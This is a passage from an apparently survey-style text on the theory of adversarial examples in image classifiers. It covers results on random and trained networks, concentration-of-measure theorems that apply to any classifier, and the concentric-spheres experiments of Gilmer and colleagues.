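ReLU networks need a different argument because their gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. Bubeck and colleagues show that a short move is unlikely to switch any particular unit, so the total change in the gradient is small. Their theorems cover two-layer networks and allow the hidden layer to be much wider than the input, as long as its width does not grow exponentially with n. They also tested random ReLU networks with one to six hidden layers. With one hidden layer and more than about 50 input dimensions and 50 hidden units, a single gradient step reversed the output for every sampled input. Deeper networks needed more input dimensions and wider layers for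 the step to succeed every time.

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the proof to any fixed number of layers, provided each layer's width is at most a fixed power of any other's. The theorem holds in the limit, and its conditions are far from those of any network in use. The proof requires the narrowest layer to be wider than a multiple of the logarithm of the widest, raised to the power 240 for each hidden layer. For a width of 3,072, the logarithm is about 8, and 8 to the power 240 has 217 digits. The evidence that ordinary widths are enough comes from experiments by Bubeck and colleagues.

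Bartlett and colleagues also show that the fragility result needs some limit on the number of layers. If the number of layers grows as a suitable power of n, a random ReLU network can compute an almost constant function. Such a network has no adversarial inputs, but it is useless as a classifier because it gives nearly every input the same output.

Montanari and Wu (2022) removed the limit on width in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*. They proved that, for a broad class of activation functions, one gradient step is enough to produce an adversarial example however fast the width grows, so extreme width does not make a random network robust. Their proof needs the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, not in every direction around x. Because the gradient depends on the same random weights as the network, they fix the numbers that the first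 layer computes from x. The parts of the weight vectors perpendicular to x are still random, and they make up most of the gradient.

### Convolutional networks

All the proofs in this series up to 2022 concern fully connected networks, while most image classifiers in this literature are convolutional. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) extends the result to random convolutional ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers, using an argument that does not rely on near-linearity. Applying the same rotation to the channel values at every position of the input does not change the distribution of a random network's output, so a fixed input can be treated as a random choice from all its rotated copies. When the network's output takes each sign on a substantial fraction of those copies, an isoperimetric inequality implies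 that almost every copy lies near one with the opposite sign. The argument shows that an adversarial input exists but gives no way to find it.

Daniely and Mehalel used near-linearity again to prove that a single gradient step also produces an adversarial input for convolutional networks. If most of the input's values are not close to zero, the step has length of order ‖x‖/√n, as in the fully connected case. Their proof requires a fixed number of layers, a number of channels that does not grow too much from layer to layer, and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU.

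Both convolutional theorems also require the number of channels, including the number in the input, to grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the image size. Colour photographs have three channels at any resolution, so neither theorem strictly covers networks that take them as input.

A more basic limitation of the whole series is that trained networks don't have random weights. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether training preserves the near-linearity, and Sotoudeh and Thakur's measurements of trained networks suggest that it often doesn't. Attack distances may still be similar in trained and random networks. Daniely and Schacham trained small networks to tell odd from even MNIST digits, after scaling the digits to length 28, and found adversarial inputs for most of them a few units away. The proofs for random networks predict a distance of this order, but they don't explain why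 the distance stays so small after training.

### When training chooses a fragile network

In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) describe datasets that a two-layer ReLU network can classify robustly, and prove that gradient training still converges to a fragile network.

The proof uses an earlier result, by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky, about which weights training approaches when many settings could label the training data correctly. The result applies when training uses the logistic or exponential loss with very small steps and at some point gets every training point right. Up to an overall scale, the weights then approach a solution that satisfies the first-order conditions for minimizing the sum of squared weights while keeping every training score at least 1 on the correct side of zero. For a linear classifier without a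 bias term, the smallest such weights also put the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training point, so one might expect training to favour robustness.

The paper gives an example of a network that is robust to small changes in its training points. Each of the n training points lies on a different coordinate axis at distance √n from the origin, and half are labeled positive and half negative. The network fits them with one hidden unit per point, and each unit has a bias that keeps it off except near its own point. An attacker has to move a training point by at least √n/2 to switch on any other unit, so no smaller change can reverse the point's label.

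A second network has weight vectors half as long and no biases. It gives the same scores on the training data with smaller weights, so it does better by the criterion that training follows. But at each training point, all the other units are exactly at the threshold of switching on. Starting from a positive point, an attacker can switch on all n/2 negative units at once. Each adds only 4/n to the negative side, but together they lower the score from 1 to −1. This change to the input has length 2√2, or about 2.8, whereas the robust network withstands any change shorter than 27.7 when n = 3,072. As in the linear calculation, many small effects add up, but here they come from hidden units instead of pixels.

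The general theorem covers m training points of length √n that are nearly perpendicular to one another, with a substantial share in each class. It requires m to be less than roughly n/(3p), where p is the largest inner product between two of the points. A single change, added to the points of one class and subtracted from those of the other, then reverses the network's label for every training point. The length of this change is of order √(n/m). With few points, that is comparable to √n, so the network becomes provably fragile only as the dataset grows. If m is proportional to n, the length is constant. The change depends only on the training data, so it works against any two-layer network that this kind of training could produce, whatever its width or starting weights.

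The theorem applies to attacks on the training points in datasets with fewer points than dimensions. In experiments with random points and random labels, Vardi and colleagues found the same behaviour with up to n^1.5 points in n dimensions, or about 32,000 points when n is 1,000. One change much shorter than √n reversed the network's classifications of all the points with the smallest scores, which made up at least 92% of the data. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference. They trained these networks until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰, much further than usual, to get close to the solution the theory describes.

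Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, removed both restrictions by assuming that the data form clusters. All points in a cluster share a label, and the cluster centres have length √n and are nearly perpendicular. The training set can be arbitrarily large, and needs only slightly more examples than there are clusters. A trained network of any width classifies new examples accurately, but it is still fragile on them. A change much shorter than √n reverses its prediction, while some other two-layer network would withstand changes of order √n. In this setting, the same implicit bias of training produces both the accuracy and the fragility.

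The assumptions about the clusters are strict at realistic sizes. For n = 3,072 and exactly perpendicular centres, the condition allows at most nine clusters, even if each has a radius of about 1 and a centre 55 from the origin. If the radius equals the centre's distance from the origin, even two clusters need an n of about 1.4 million. These conditions are sufficient, and the behaviour may well extend beyond them, as it did in experiments by Vardi and colleagues. The proofs cover only two-layer networks, so they give no guarantee for the deep networks that classify photographs.

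### Directions that the training data never use

Melamed and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, study networks trained on data that lie in a flat, low-dimensional subspace of the input space. The way gradient descent updates weights suggests why these networks are vulnerable. Each update to a hidden unit's weight vector is a weighted sum of training inputs, so it lies in the same subspace. The part of the weight vector perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random starting value throughout training, unless the method also penalises large weights. If the data occupy 100 of 3,072 dimensions, the first-layer weights never change in the other 2,972. The network can keep a random slope in those directions, which doesn't affect its outputs on the training data but which an attacker can exploit.

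This may also explain why enlarging images made the networks of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues more fragile but had little effect on Tanay and Griffin's linear SVM. A CIFAR-10 image enlarged to 256 by 256 pixels by copying has 196,608 coordinates, but all such images lie in a subspace of 3,072 dimensions. The weight vector of a linear SVM is a weighted sum of training images, so the SVM's output has no slope perpendicular to the space they span. A network that starts from random weights has one, and ordinary training does little to remove it. The argument is looser for convolutional networks, which reuse the same weights at every position. If this explanation is right, smaller starting weights or a penalty on large weights should help, at least against attacks that leave the subspace.

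### Too few parameters

A network can also be fragile because it is too small to fit its training data smoothly. Bubeck and Sellke proved in 2021, under certain assumptions about the data, that fitting noisy labels smoothly takes roughly as many parameters as the number of training examples times the input dimension. A smooth fit has a small Lipschitz constant, the largest change in score per unit of distance anywhere in the input space. This constant is the C in Petersen and Zech's robustness guarantee.

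CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so the product is about 150 million parameters. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, since photographs may not satisfy the law's assumptions. The constructions of Vardi and colleagues illustrate the gap between fitting data and fitting it smoothly. Two hidden units are enough to label their training points correctly, but their robust network uses one unit per training point, each with one weight per input dimension, so its size is also about the number of examples times the dimension.

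Frei and colleagues read the law as a sign that robustness might require more parameters than fitting the data does. But adding parameters doesn't guarantee robustness. Their theorem holds at any width, so gradient training can still leave networks far above the minimum size fragile. The extra parameters make a smooth solution possible, but training may also need something else, such as adversarial examples or a penalty on the gradient, to reach it.

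The law also doesn't determine how fragile a small network is in practice. A single steep spot far from any real image is enough to make the Lipschitz constant large, so a large constant doesn't show that typical images lie close to errors. The law doesn't apply to a small network that doesn't fit the noisy labels. But if a network fits the noise and is much smaller than the required size, no training method can make it smooth.

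## Concentration theorems that apply to any classifier

Random weights, gradient training and too few parameters can each make a network fragile, but some other classifier for the same task might still be robust. Another group of theorems rules this out for certain input distributions. These theorems apply to every possible classifier, including ones nobody knows how to build.

### How sets grow in high dimensions

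The ε-expansion of a set consists of every point within distance ε of the set. In many high-dimensional spaces, any set that holds half the probability has an ε-expansion that covers almost all of the probability, even when ε is small. This is called concentration of measure. The concentration function α(ε) is the largest share of the probability that the ε-expansion of such a set can miss.

The standard case is a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, with points spread evenly over it and distance measured along the surface. An isoperimetric inequality that goes back to the mathematician Paul Lévy covers every set that makes up at least half of the sphere. Whatever its shape, its expansion is at least as large as that of a half sphere. The expansion of a half sphere covers at least this share of the surface:

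1 − √(π/8)·exp(−(n−1)ε²/2)

With n = 500 and ε = 0.2, about an eighth of the way from the equator to a pole, the expansion covers all but about 3 in 100,000 points on the sphere. With n = 3 and the same ε, the formula guarantees only 40% coverage, although the expansion starts with half the sphere and actually covers 60%. Covering 99% of the sphere takes an ε of about 0.13 for n = 500 and 0.007 for n = 150,528.

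### The proof on the sphere

Shafahi and colleagues turn this into a theorem about classifiers in four steps.

1. Pick a class c to which the classifier assigns at most half of the sphere. At most one class can fail this condition.
2. The points with any other label then cover at least half of the sphere, so their ε-expansion misses a share of at most δ = √(π/8)·exp(−(n−1)ε²/2).
3. The missed points are exactly the safe ones. The classifier labels them c, and it gives the same label to everything within ε of them.
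4. Real inputs from class c might crowd into this safe region. If their density is never more than V_c times the uniform density, the chance that a random input from the class is safe is at most V_c·δ.

With probability at least 1 − V_c·δ, the classifier either misclassifies the input or gives a different label to some point within ε of it. The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the decision boundary or how the classifier was trained. The result also holds for the ℓ2 norm, because a straight line between two points on a sphere is shorter than the path along the surface.

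For n = 500 and ε = 0.2, at most 3% of the inputs in a class with V_c = 1,000 are safe. Once V_c reaches about 35,000, the theorem no longer limits the share of safe inputs.

Because the theorem uses the original-label definition, it also counts changes that alter the true class. For example, if the true classes are the northern and southern halves of the sphere, a perfect classifier's boundary is the equator, and nearly every input lies within 0.2 of it.

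### The cube of possible images

Images with values between 0 and 1 fill a cube, not a sphere, and no single shape in the cube has the role of the half sphere. Shafahi and colleagues therefore use a result about Gaussian noise. For a standard Gaussian vector, whose coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the sets that grow most slowly when expanded are half-spaces, the regions on one side of a flat boundary. If a half-space has probability 1/2, expanding it by a distance t raises its probability to Φ(t), the chance that a standard normal variable is below t.

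Applying Φ to each coordinate turns a Gaussian vector into a uniformly random point of the cube. The slope of Φ is never more than 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, so this shrinks every distance by a factor of at least 2.5. A step of length ε in the cube therefore does at least as much as a step of length 2.5ε in the Gaussian space. The resulting theorem has the same form as before. For a class that receives at most half of the cube, the probability of an error or a differently labeled point within ℓ2 distance ε is at least:

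1 − U_c·exp(−πε²)/(2πε)

The published theorem has −2πε² in the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out that this is a misprint and that the paper's proof gives −πε². At ε = 1, the misprint makes the safe share look 23 times smaller than it should.

U_c is an upper bound on the density of class c. The cube has volume 1, so a class spread evenly over it has density 1 everywhere and U_c = 1, the lowest possible value. In that case, at most 0.7% of inputs are safe from perturbations of size ε = 1. The input dimension n appears in the bound only when the perturbation budget is stated per pixel. In terms of the mean squared error γ = ε²/n, the exponent becomes −πnγ. If U_c stays bounded as n grows, almost every input becomes vulnerable to an arbitrarily small average change per pixel.

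That condition is hard to meet, because a class that occupies a region of volume v must have a U_c of at least 1/v, and volumes shrink very fast in high dimensions. Suppose a class of 32 by 32 colour images uses only 90% of the range of each of its 3,072 values and is otherwise spread evenly. Its volume is 0.9 to the power 3,072, so U_c is more than 10^140. The theorem then guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 10, an average change of 0.18 per value, which is plainly visible.

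Shafahi and colleagues also prove a weaker result, which guarantees only that some input of the class has a differently labeled point within ε. It applies if the region where the class can occur has a volume of at least ½·exp(−πε²). For ε = 10, a value they use in their own attacks on photographs, the threshold is about 2 × 10^−137. This condition is stricter than the number suggests, because in a 224 by 224 colour image, a box of that volume spans 99.8% of the range of every pixel's colour values.

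### Changes limited pixel by pixel

The guarantee is much weaker for ℓ∞ changes. The ℓ∞ size of a change is never more than its ℓ2 length, so the same formula holds for both. But an ℓ∞ budget of 1 lets an attacker turn any image into any other, and experiments commonly use a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031. At that budget, the formula gives a probability below zero. A sharper version, which keeps Φ instead of approximating it, only guarantees that a set filling half the cube grows to fill 53% of it.

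A cleverer proof wouldn't help much, because some sets do grow this slowly. Suppose a classifier labels each point by whether one particular pixel value is above 0.5. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.031 can change the label only if that value is already between 0.469 and 0.531, as it is in about 6% of the cube. If the classifier instead uses the average of all 3,072 values, the same attacker can change almost every label, because the average for a random point of the cube has a standard deviation of only about 0.005. Both classifiers split the cube in half with a flat boundary, but a theorem about all classifiers must hold for the first one too, so it can't guarantee that this attacker will succeed on more than about 6% of the cube.

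Having many classes helps the attacker a little. With 1,000 classes, the classifier assigns at least one of them no more than a thousandth of the cube. If that class's inputs are spread evenly over a region of that size, the sharper bound guarantees that about 23% of them are vulnerable to perturbations of size 0.031.

For sparse (ℓ0) attacks, Shafahi and colleagues prove a separate bound of 1 − 2U_c·exp(−k²/n), where k is the number of values changed and n is the total number of values in the image. With U_c = 1, changing 128 of the 3,072 values in a small colour image is enough to attack 99% of inputs. For a 224 by 224 image, changing about 900 of the 150,528 values is enough. The number of changes grows as √n, so the fraction of the image that the attacker has to change falls from 4% to 0.6%.

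### Starting from a small error rate

A second kind of theorem assumes that the classifier makes some mistakes. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) proves one for any space of inputs with a distance and a probability distribution. If the space is concentrated, meaning that its concentration function falls quickly, and the classifier has even a small constant error rate, then almost every input is close to one it misclassifies. The theorem does not require a particular shape of space or an upper bound on the density.

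The proof expands the error set twice, first by b₁ and then by b₂. If the error set has probability greater than α(b₁), the first expansion must cover more than half of the space. If it didn't, the points farther than b₁ from every error would have probability at least one half, and by concentration, all but at most α(b₁) of the space would lie within b₁ of them. The error set is too large to fit in the remainder, so some error would lie within b₁ of one of these points, which is a contradiction. The second expansion then covers all but at most α(b₂) of the space.

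On the sphere with n = 500, a classifier that errs on 1% of inputs needs b₁ = 0.13, and another 0.13 brings the total reached to 99%. Lowering the error rate barely helps. A classifier that errs on one input in 1,000 has errors within 0.29 of 99% of inputs, instead of 0.26. For one that errs on one in a million, the distance is 0.36. To stay robust at a fixed distance as n grows, a classifier needs an error rate that shrinks exponentially with n. (These distances are upper limits. An isoperimetric inequality for the particular space gives somewhat smaller ones, as in the bound that Gilmer and colleagues proved for data on two concentric spheres.)

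The same argument covers the Gaussian distribution, the cube, the solid ball and random permutations. It also covers every distribution with independent coordinates, called a product distribution, if distance is the number of coordinates changed. With 3,072 independent coordinates and a 1% error rate, changing about 170 of them is enough to reach an error from 99% of inputs. Mahloujifar and colleagues suggest that natural spaces are more likely than not to be concentrated in this way. That may be true of the spaces mathematicians study, but the result for product distributions doesn't apply directly to photographs, because neighbouring pixels are far from independent.

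*Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) extends results of this kind to a wider set of distributions, using an inequality that relates how far probability must be moved to how much the distribution changes. It concludes that no classifier for these distributions withstands changes about as large as the natural noise in the problem.

### Images from a smooth generator

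Both approaches so far put conditions on the distribution of images. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) instead assumes that a generator produces the images. Like many image-generating networks, the generator turns a latent vector of d independent standard normal numbers into an image. It must be smooth, so that a small change in the latent vector changes the image only slightly. In the simplest case, moving the latent vector by a distance t moves the image by at most L·t, for some constant L.

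The proof carries the classifier's regions back to the latent space and applies the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality there. If no class has more than half of the probability, the share of images whose label changes within a distance η is at least:

1 − √(π/2)·exp(−(η/L)²/2)

For η = 2L this is 83%. To judge whether 2L is small, Fawzi and colleagues scale the images so that their average length equals that of the latent vectors, which is about √d. If L is 1, a change of 2L is 20% of an image's length for d = 100 and 2% for d = 10,000. The relevant dimension is therefore the number of latent variables, not the number of pixels, so enlarging an image does not increase it.

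The altered image in this theorem is itself an output of the generator, so the attack never leaves the set of possible images. A classifier could be far more fragile to changes that do leave this set, but Fawzi and colleagues show how to modify any such classifier to narrow the gap. The new classifier finds the possible image closest to its input and returns the old classifier's label for that image. If every possible image that the old classifier labels differently from x is at least r away from x, an attacker has to move x by at least r/2 to change the new classifier's answer. Allowing changes that leave the set therefore can't tighten a limit that applies to every classifier by more than a factor of two.

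Vulnerability also increases with the number of classes in this setting. A latent step of length 1 can change the label of at least 68% of images with two equally likely classes, 89% with ten and 98% with 1,000. The theorem also gives one reason why attacks transfer between models. If two classifiers disagree on at most a fraction δ of the images, the share of images on which a single change fools both is at most 2δ lower than the share on which it would fool one.

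All these figures describe the most robust classifier possible, which with two classes has a flat boundary in the latent space. Other classifiers can be much less robust. Fawzi and colleagues consider one whose two classes alternate like the squares of a checkerboard. With d = 100, a latent step of 0.05 changes the label of at least 99% of images, compared with 4% for a flat boundary through the middle.

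Trained networks are also much less robust than the limit allows. Fawzi and colleagues fitted a generator with d = 100 to CIFAR-10 and estimated its smoothness. Their bound implied that, for any classifier, a change of at most 10% of the image's length would alter the label of a quarter of the images. A change of 0.2% was enough for an adversarially trained network, and 0.02% was enough for the same kind of network with ordinary training. Even if the assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't rule out classifiers 50 times as robust as the adversarially trained network, so most of the observed fragility must have another cause.

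*Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) adapts the argument to a separate generator for each class and to classifiers that make some errors. The limit then depends mainly on the ratio of the budget to the generators' largest smoothness constant.

### What the theorems assume

| | Data | Classifier | Measure of change | Covers a perfect classifier? |
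|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues | Sphere or cube, with a density ceiling for each class | Any, for classes that receive at most half of the space | ℓ2, with a separate bound for ℓ0; weak for ℓ∞ on the cube | Yes |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any concentrated space | Any with an error rate that is not too small | Whichever distance the space is concentrated in | No |
| Fawzi and colleagues | Outputs of a smooth generator with Gaussian inputs | Any; the simple bound needs every class to have at most half of the probability | Any norm in which the generator is smooth | Yes |

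Fawzi and colleagues use the prediction-change definition, while Mahloujifar and colleagues use the error-set definition in their main theorem and prove a prediction-change version in an appendix.

A theorem about every classifier also applies to people. Fawzi and colleagues point out that if a smooth generator with many latent variables produced natural images, small changes would fool human vision on any task. If small changes don't fool people, then natural images do not come from such a generator. The same reasoning applies to the other theorems, because the true labeling is itself a way of dividing up the space. In a strongly concentrated space with balanced classes, most inputs must lie close to a true boundary, so we can't also assume that small changes don't change the correct label. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) make a related point in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage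 Computational Hardness*. When a person serves as the robust ground truth for images, nobody can rule out a robust classifier, because the human labeling would be one.

### Attacks that aim at a chosen class

The theorems above guarantee that an input with some other label is nearby, but an attacker may want a particular label. The region with that label might fill only a small part of the cube, but the basic concentration argument needs a set that fills half of it. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the cube theorem to this case in 2026. Their proof expands the target region twice, much as Mahloujifar and colleagues expand the error set.

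The argument assumes that every label receives at least a share V₀ of the cube, where V₀ does not shrink as n grows. Expanding the target label's region by about √(ln(1/V₀)/π) then makes it fill half of the cube. Expanding it by a further ε leaves at most exp(−πε²) of the cube's volume outside it. Choosing the label therefore adds at most 0.86 to the ℓ2 length of the perturbation if V₀ is a tenth, and 1.5 if it is a thousandth, whatever the size of the image.

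This extra distance is fixed, so it matters less for larger images. If an untargeted attack may change each value by 0.01 on average, the ℓ2 length of the change is 0.55 for a 32 by 32 colour image, and adding 1.5 nearly quadruples it. For a 224 by 224 colour image, the length is 3.9, and adding 1.5 increases it by less than 40%.

The assumption about V₀ may not hold, even for an accurate classifier. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues argue that it is reasonable because the average share is one divided by the number of classes, and an accurate classifier has to give each class a fair amount of the cube. But nearly all of the cube consists of images that look like random noise. Accuracy on photographs puts little constraint on how a classifier labels those images, so it could assign almost all of them to one class. The theorem also requires the source class to have a bounded density, as the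 untargeted version does.

In their experiments, the extra perturbation that targeted attacks needed did tend to shrink as image resolution rose. They attacked networks that classify photographs of food into 30 classes. At 64 by 64 pixels, targeted attacks needed a mean squared error 3.6 times that of untargeted ones, averaged over target classes. At 400 by 400 pixels, the ratio was 2.6. On a set of AI-generated images, where the task was to name the generator, the ratio fell at first but ended at 3.9, slightly above its starting value of 3.5.

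### Ways around the theorems

The most important exception is very high density. If U_c grows exponentially with n, it can cancel the exponential term in the cube theorem. This happens when most of a class's probability sits in a region of exponentially small volume. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call such a class localized, and whether classes of photographs are localized has to be measured. If the images lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the cube, U_c is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues reply that one can thicken the surface by adding random noise to every pixel, then attack the noisy images. But this doesn't lower U_c much. If the images vary in only 100 of 3,072 dimensions, and the noise spreads them over a tenth of the range in each of the others, they still occupy only about 10^−2,972 of the cube.

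In the theorem by Fawzi and colleagues, the corresponding exceptions are generators with few latent variables or generators that are not smooth. Using a separate generator for each class counts as not smooth, because the image can change abruptly when the class changes.

Shafahi and colleagues also suggest reducing the number of dimensions before classifying, for example by compressing the image. This could help if it doesn't raise U_c much or discard information the classifier needs.

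Another option is to let the classifier answer "don't know". It can then leave most of the cube without a class label, so an attacker may find no wrong label nearby. The attacker can still push images into the "don't know" region, but the classifier then refuses to answer rather than giving a false answer. This helps if someone can handle the refusals, but it is little use to a car that has to read a traffic sign.

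The last exception is computational hardness, because errors may lie near every input but be too hard to find. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, show that hardness does not protect the classifier when the coordinates are independent and distance is the number of coordinates changed. If the classifier has a constant error rate, a polynomial-time attack finds an error for almost every input by changing on the order of √n of the n coordinates. The attacker only needs to query the classifier's answers and the true labels, and to draw fresh samples from the distribution.

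Garg and colleagues found a case where computational hardness does help. They take any task and a classifier that has errors near many of its inputs, and attach a short digital signature to each input. The new classifier checks the signature and gives no answer if it doesn't match. An attacker who alters the input has to forge a new signature, which nobody can do in a reasonable time if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. With unlimited time, the attacker could try every possible signature, so the adversarial inputs still exist. This doesn't contradict the result for independent coordinates, because a signature depends on the rest of the input.

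A second construction doesn't use refusals. On a yes-or-no task, an attacker with unlimited time can make the classifier wrong about half the time, while an attacker limited to polynomial time almost never succeeds. Both tasks are artificial because their inputs come with signatures, which photographs lack. Garg and colleagues leave open whether computational hardness could protect an ordinary image classifier.

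## The concentric-spheres experiments

The concentration theorems limit how robust a classifier can be, but they don't show how close trained networks come to that limit. This is hard to check on photographs, because nobody knows the distribution they come from or the correct label of every possible image. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues therefore invented a task in which both are known exactly, which they described in *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), an early version of their paper on high-dimensional geometry.

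### The task and the attack

Each input is a point in 500 dimensions. Half of the points are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 centered at the origin, and half over a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same center. The classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. A simple rule does this perfectly by checking whether the point's distance from the origin is more or less than 1.15.

Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million random points. This network, mentioned earlier, made no errors on 20 million new points, 10 million from each sphere. They then searched for errors with projected gradient descent, rescaling the point to its original length after every step to keep it on the same sphere. Its true label therefore couldn't change, and it was as probable as any other point on that sphere. They designed the search to test the idea,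 popular at the time, that adversarial inputs lie outside the region that real data occupy.

The search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. Two random points on that sphere are typically 1.41 apart, and even the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart. So a typical point is far closer to an error than to any other point in a test set of that size. When the search could leave the sphere, it found points in the gap between the spheres, at an average distance of 0.08, that the network classified as belonging to the outer sphere. These points were on average 1.07 from the center, about halfway from the inner sphere to the ideal boundary.

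Two-dimensional slices through the input space help explain why random testing missed the errors. In a random slice, the network's boundary was close to the ideal circle of radius 1.15. In a slice containing a direction found by the attack, the boundary was badly warped, and the network confidently assigned some points of length greater than 2 to the inner sphere. In a slice spanned by two such directions, it misclassified the entire outer circle. Random points in 500 dimensions almost never fall near a particular two-dimensional slice, so these errors add almost nothing to the error rate.

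The errors seem to depend on high dimension. The later version of the paper reports that the attack found no errors below 100 dimensions, while the early version gives a limit of around 60. With two dimensions and 100 training points, the network appeared to make no errors on either circle.

### How the error rate limits the distance

Suppose a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong. To keep the errors as far as possible from a typical point, it should put them all in a single round cap around a pole, by an isoperimetric inequality for the sphere. The average distance to such a cap is easy to estimate. In high dimensions, a random point's height along the line through the poles is roughly normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. The cap contains the highest share μ of points, so its edge is at height

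Φ⁻¹(1−μ)/√n

where Φ⁻¹(1−μ) is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability μ. Most points are near height 0, so this is also approximately the average distance to the cap. No classifier with the same error rate can have a larger average distance, however it was trained.

For a 1% error rate in 500 dimensions, the limit is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. Doubling that distance requires an error rate of about 2 in a million, because the cap must then start at 4.65 standard deviations. The table gives the approximate limit for other error rates and for the dimensions of small and medium-sized colour images.

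| Error rate on the inner sphere | n = 500 | n = 3,072 | n = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 | 0.042 | 0.006 |
| 1 in a million | 0.21 | 0.086 | 0.012 |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.017 |

Reducing a classifier's error rate a billionfold increases the distance to the nearest error by a factor of just under three. Two random points are about 1.41 apart in every column, so errors get closer relative to the typical distance between points as the dimension grows.

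The formula gives only an upper limit on the average distance to an error. At the same error rate, a classifier with its errors scattered in many small patches could have them much closer to typical points. To see how close real networks come to the limit, Gilmer and colleagues trained three kinds of network on the 500-dimensional task: the ReLU design described above, a much larger one with eight hidden layers and more than 29 million parameters, and a simpler "quadratic" network. They trained each kind on five different amounts of data, from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply. At several stages of training, they estimated each network's error rate from 100,000 random points and the average distance to an error by running the attack from 100 points.

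The results closely followed the curve for a single cap. The largest networks did about as well as the quadratic ones, despite having far more complicated boundaries. On this task, then, the error rate is enough to explain the nearby errors. A network that is wrong on 1% of the sphere must have errors about 0.10 away or closer, and the errors of these networks were about as far away as that limit allows. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that the question to answer is why the networks make any errors at all.

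The fit may be somewhat worse than it looks. The attack can overestimate the distance to the nearest error, and some networks appeared to do slightly better than the theoretical limit. The comparison also leaves out networks whose error rates were too low to measure with 100,000 points, such as the first ReLU network. That network made no errors on 10 million points from the inner sphere, so its error rate there is probably below 3 in 10 million. At that rate, the formula would allow an average distance of at least 0.22, but the attack found errors at 0.18.

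### A network whose boundary is an ellipsoid

It is hard to say exactly where a ReLU network goes wrong, which is why the experiments included the quadratic network. It has one hidden layer, and each hidden unit squares a weighted sum of the inputs. The network adds up these squares, multiplies the total by a learned number and adds another. After a suitable rotation of the input x into new coordinates z, its decision boundary is

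α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + αₙzₙ² = 1

The decision boundary is an ellipsoid centred on the origin, with radius 1/√αᵢ along axis i. The network makes no errors if the ellipsoid fits between the two spheres, so every radius must be between 1 and 1.3, and every αᵢ between 0.59 and 1. If some αᵢ is greater than 1, the ellipsoid passes inside the inner sphere along that axis, and the network misclassifies points on the inner sphere there. If some αᵢ is below 0.59, the ellipsoid extends beyond the outer sphere along that axis, and the network misclassifies points on the outer sphere.

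We can therefore find out whether this network makes any errors by checking 500 numbers, without running an attack. A network can be wrong about most of the axes and still be extremely accurate. The squared coordinates of a point on the inner sphere add up to 1, so at a random point each is about 1/n on average, and the sum on the left of the equation is close to the average of the αᵢ. An αᵢ that is too large offsets one that is too small, and the network gets the right answer as long as the average is well inside the allowed range.

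For example, suppose 250 of the 500 values are 0.4 and the other 250 are 1.2. Every value is outside the range, but the average is 0.8. Gilmer and colleagues estimate the error rate by treating the sum as approximately normal. For these values, their method gives an error rate of less than one in a trillion on either sphere, though they warn that the approximation is less certain for such rare events. In two dimensions, with one value of 0.4 and one of 1.2, there is too little averaging for the errors to cancel, and the network misclassifies a third of the inner circle.

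An attacker can undo the cancellation. A typical point on the inner sphere has about half of its squared length along the 250 axes with the larger value. The network misclassifies the point once that share exceeds three quarters, because 0.4 × 0.25 + 1.2 × 0.75 = 1. The attacker can reach this threshold by rotating the point 15 degrees, which moves it a distance of 0.26. Nearly every point on the inner sphere is about this close to an error, although a random test would almost certainly never find one.

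Small networks rely on the same averaging. A quadratic network with 1,000 hidden units can respond to at most 1,000 directions, so in 2,000 dimensions at least half of the input directions have no effect on its output, and it must misclassify some points. Gilmer and colleagues trained such a network and estimated its error rate at 10⁻²¹ on the inner sphere and 10⁻⁹ on the outer one. Eliminating errors entirely may therefore require a much larger network than making them very rare.

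### Training on limited and unlimited data

A quadratic network with 1,000 hidden units, trained on an unlimited supply of points, learned a perfect solution in 500 dimensions. All 500 values of αᵢ were in the allowed range, so it had no adversarial inputs on either sphere. High dimension therefore did not make errors inevitable on this task. The first ReLU network also had unlimited data but still had errors, so the form of the network mattered too. The quadratic network's decision boundary is an ellipsoid centred on the origin, which is an unusually good match for a pair of spheres centred there.

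The result changed when they trained the quadratic network repeatedly on a fixed set of a million points. It made no errors on 20 million new points, but at least 65% of its axes were wrong. The published details of this run are inconsistent. The early version reports 394 incorrect axes out of 500 and an estimated error rate of about 10⁻¹¹, but it gives the size of the training set as a million points in the text and 100,000 in the figure caption. In the later version, the text and caption give different error estimates and different counts of wrong axes, 325 in one and 394 in the other.

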